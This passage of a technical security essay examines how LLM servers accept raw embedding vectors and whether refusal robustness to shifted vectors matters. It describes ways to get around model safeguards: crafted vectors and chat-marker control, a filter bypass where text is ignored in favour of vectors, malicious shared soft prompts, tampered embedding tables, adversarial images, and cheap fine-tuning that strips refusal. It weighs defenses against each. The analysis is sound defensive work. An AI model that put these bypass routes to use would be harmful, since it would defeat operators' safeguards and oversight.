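Several serving programs accept vectors as prompts. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* says that operators have to switch the feature on and should do so only "for trusted users" because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes the same input for Amazon's AI chips and suggests using it for vectors from image encoders or document-retrieval systems. SGLang lists text, token IDs and vectors as alternative inputs to its basic generation interface and doesn't mention a switch for vectors.

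The client's control over the prompt depends on the interface. In vLLM's chat interface, the server adds the chat markers, but in the older completions interface, a client that sends vectors has to include the system prompt and all chat markers itself, so it can shift their vectors too.

The checks these programs describe are meant to protect the server rather than the model's refusal behavior. NVIDIA's Dynamo software limits prompts to 10 megabytes, which allows roughly 600 vectors with 4,096 coordinates of 32 bits each. According to *Security*, vLLM limits a client's vectors to 2 gibibytes of memory by default. Both limits restrict the size of the input, regardless of where its vectors lie in embedding space.

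A filter that reads only a request's text field may also check words that the model never receives. If a request to NVIDIA's Dynamo contains both text and vectors, the software ignores the text and gives the model the vectors. An outsider could exploit this with any vectors, so better refusal within cells wouldn't fix it. The operator has to reject such requests or filter the input that the model receives.

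Security flaws can offer a more serious route. In November 2025, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2025-62164*, a notice that malformed prompt vectors could crash vLLM and might let an attacker run code on the server. It listed version 0.11.1 as the fix. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), that fix only switched the feature off by default, and versions before 0.13.0 still lacked the necessary check. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has listed two later problems. *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a crash fixed in vLLM 0.24.0, and *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes a way around the earlier protection, fixed in 0.26.0.

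None of these notices is about refusal, but an operator should deal with such flaws before worrying about cells. Access control matters too, because the vLLM project warns that its API key protects only some of the server's functions, and the unprotected ones can include changing the model's weights. The project recommends a proxy that lets users reach only approved functions.

Outsiders can't fine-tune the model hosted on a patched and well-protected server, but if its weights are public, they can download and fine-tune a copy. In-cell refusal on the server therefore matters mainly when the server offers something a local copy doesn't, such as private data, connected tools or an operator's own fine-tuned version. Most such servers can restrict input to token IDs. For those that need to accept vectors from untrusted clients, snapping the vectors to token embeddings would interfere with soft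 prompts, so in-cell refusal could be a useful defense. Operators can also monitor outputs, which works regardless of where the vectors lie but may miss harmful answers.

### Shared soft prompts

A soft prompt is the clearest case in which an outsider might want vectors to stay in their cells. Someone publishes a file of vectors, and a reviewer looks up the nearest tokens to find out what it does. Khashabi and colleagues showed with harmless tasks that the decoded text can have little to do with the prompt's effect. The person at risk may be an ordinary user who attaches the soft prompt in good faith, so users' ability to fine-tune their own models doesn't rule out this threat.

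The publisher could instead share an altered model or a LoRA adapter, but an adapter has no nearest tokens that could reassure a reviewer. vLLM advises operators to let only trusted administrators load adapters while the server is running, and the same rule makes sense for soft prompts.

Snapping each vector of a shared soft prompt to its nearest token would make the prompt safe in the same way as text, but usually also useless. Each vector's distance from its nearest token is only partly informative. A strict limit on that distance would reject most of the useful soft prompts from the skill-transfer experiments, while the GPT-OSS prompt could pass.

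A reviewer therefore has to test the model with the soft prompt attached, on both harmful requests and the task the publisher describes. These tests can still miss behavior that appears only on particular inputs. Kongsomjit and colleagues' method of describing soft prompts in ordinary language may help the reviewer choose what to test, but its descriptions are incomplete.

Soft prompts made by the operator don't need this kind of review. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) distorts clients' vectors for privacy and trains a soft prompt on the server to compensate for the distortion. An operator who snaps every input vector would destroy this prompt too, so snapping has to exempt the operator's own vectors.

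### Redistributed checkpoints

Someone who redistributes a model can change its embedding table. Ordinary text still produces the same token IDs, but the altered table maps those IDs to different vectors, so even users who only type text are exposed to vectors that an outsider chose.

The changed rows don't have to stay in their original cells, because the tokenizer assigns token IDs without using the embedding table. The cell would matter only if a reviewer compared the altered table with the original by checking that each changed row was still closest to the same token's original row. Subtracting one table from the other is easier and reveals shifts of any size. If the input and output tables are tied, a change also affects which tokens the model predicts, which might make it easier to notice.

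The distributor can also leave the table alone and change any other weight. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which gives individual actors more chances to add harmful behavior. The defense against this is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. If the developer publishes the original file's hash and a downloaded file has the same hash, the distributor hasn't changed any weights.

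Users have to get the hash from a source the distributor doesn't control. Even a matching hash can't show that the original model was safe, and a mismatch may come from fine-tuning or compression rather than an attack. For modified models, Casper and colleagues discuss statistical tests of whether two models share an origin, and cryptographic records that could prove how a developer trained a model. These can help establish where a model came from, but not whether it refuses harmful requests.

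Checking the weight files doesn't cover the rest of the server either. vLLM loads its cache files without verifying their integrity, and some of their formats can run code, so operators have to keep untrusted users from writing to the cache directories.

### Images and audio

A model that accepts images uses a separate encoder to turn them into vectors, which go into the same layers as token embeddings but don't have to be close to any token's embedding. A user of an ordinary chat service can therefore supply vectors indirectly by uploading a picture. Since the picture has no original token, there is no cell to stay in. The limit is usually how much someone can change an image before people notice.

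Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, found that images designed to manipulate a model mostly depend on a small number of their vectors. Removing those was enough to stop the manipulation. To find them, they calculate a score for each image vector eⱼ:

sⱼ = ‖∇ ‖h‖ ‖

Here h is the model's final hidden state just before it writes the first token, and the gradient is with respect to eⱼ. A high score means a small change to eⱼ has a large effect on the length of h. The defense replaces the highest-scoring vectors with zeros before the model answers.

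Zhang and colleagues use the hidden state because the first word of the answer can be uninformative. If the normal answer and the manipulated one both start with "I", the probability of that word is little help in identifying the vectors that cause the manipulation. They report that the method reduced the success rate of manipulated images to near zero while preserving the model's usefulness. However, it removes the same number of vectors from harmless images, so an operator who sets that number too high could lose details the user asked about.

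Snapping image vectors to the nearest tokens would destroy most of the visual information. Output monitoring is a better fit because it applies however the harmful instruction reached the model. vLLM and SGLang can take precomputed image vectors, which lets clients send vectors that no real picture would produce, so operators should also check whether they accept images only as files.

### Private and split inference

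In private inference, the client sends vectors so that the server's operator can't read the prompt. NVIDIA promotes prompt embeddings as a "secure alternative" to text for this reason, but its example code sends exact token embeddings from a public model. Anyone with that model's embedding table can look them up and recover the full text. Sending them therefore gives very little privacy, though it lets the server check the prompt.

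Stronger disguises make checking harder. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained a small network that transforms the vectors before they leave the client. The server then runs an unchanged Qwen3.8-27B on the transformed vectors. Of the 1,226 test questions the model had answered correctly without the transformation, it got 68 wrong with it, and 30.1% of content tokens no longer decoded to the original. A server that snapped these vectors would restore about 70% of the content tokens and replace the rest with wrong ones.

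Roopa and Roopa warn that the shift doesn't guarantee privacy. They recovered all 2,794 content tokens in 96 prompts by estimating the shift and subtracting it. A server could use the same method to check prompts, but doing so would remove the privacy the client wanted.

Secret rotations prevent such a check more thoroughly. In *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), the client multiplies every embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix U, and the server uses a version of the model adapted to the rotated vectors. A rotation preserves distances:

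‖Ux − Ue‖ = ‖x − e‖

The cells therefore keep their shapes and sizes, but the rotation hides their locations from the server. In 4,096 dimensions, a randomly rotated vector is almost at right angles to its original, so its nearest token in the public table is essentially arbitrary. The server can't monitor answers either, because it returns rotated outputs that the client converts into text.

This doesn't make in-cell refusal important, because the client in that system also supplies the adapted weights and could have fine-tuned them to remove refusal before sending them. The server's operator can restrict who uses the service, but can't rely on the model's refusal.

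In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), the client encodes the prompt with a different model, ModernBERT-large, then pools the vectors and adds noise. The server converts the result into input for a Llama model. One pooled vector can represent several tokens, so it makes little sense to ask which single token's cell it belongs to. But the server still generates the answer, so it can monitor the output.

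Casper and colleagues also describe split deployment, in which a developer keeps some layers on its own server as a step before a full release. Clients can't fine-tune those layers, which removes the easiest route around refusal. If the split comes right after the embedding layer, clients send embeddings, so in-cell refusal might matter, though the server could require token IDs instead. If the split comes later, clients send hidden states, and the cells around token embeddings don't apply.

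### Is embedding robustness useful once the weights are public?

The main argument against the cell mattering is that people with the weights can retrain the model. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defenses can only make this harder. They add that even a model that withstands thousands of training steps may lose its safeguards within minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars.

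Hossain and colleagues' results support this argument. Five of their 21 models had extra defenses, including a Llama model trained against harmful shifts in its hidden states. All five still became highly harmful under the most effective kind of tampering. Training a model to resist shifted vectors evidently doesn't protect it against changes to its weights.

Robustness could still be useful if it made misuse harder for people with limited skills or data. In one test with deliberately weakened fine-tuning, a defense called Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But against full-strength fine-tuning, the score stayed at 0.82 or above for every tuned version of the defenses. Because Booster defends against fine-tuning, even its success is little evidence about the value of resisting embedding shifts.

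A better reason to run embedding tests is that they can reveal weaknesses that ordinary text tests miss. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B after trying to remove hazardous biological knowledge from them. Models that revealed more of this knowledge under embedding shifts tended to reveal more under text attacks. Adding tests that tamper with the model improved predictions of the worst text attack's success, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when they used four tests.

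This is only modest support for testing refusal with embeddings. Most of the 65 models were successive stages of eight training runs, so they weren't independent, and training a model to forget a subject is different from training it to refuse to discuss it. In nine models trained on refusal or its removal, Che and colleagues found no clear link between tampering and text attacks. Fine-tuning was also the more conservative test, since in 64 of the 65 biology models the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack. A developer who can run only one tampering test before releasing weights should probably choose fine-tuning.

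Robustness is easier to justify for models that the developer also hosts. Users of the hosted version can't retrain it, and continuous adversarial training seems to protect against some text attacks as well as shifted vectors. But this training often makes the model refuse more harmless requests. An operator who only wants to stop in-cell shifts can block all of them by accepting only token IDs, which doesn't increase refusals.
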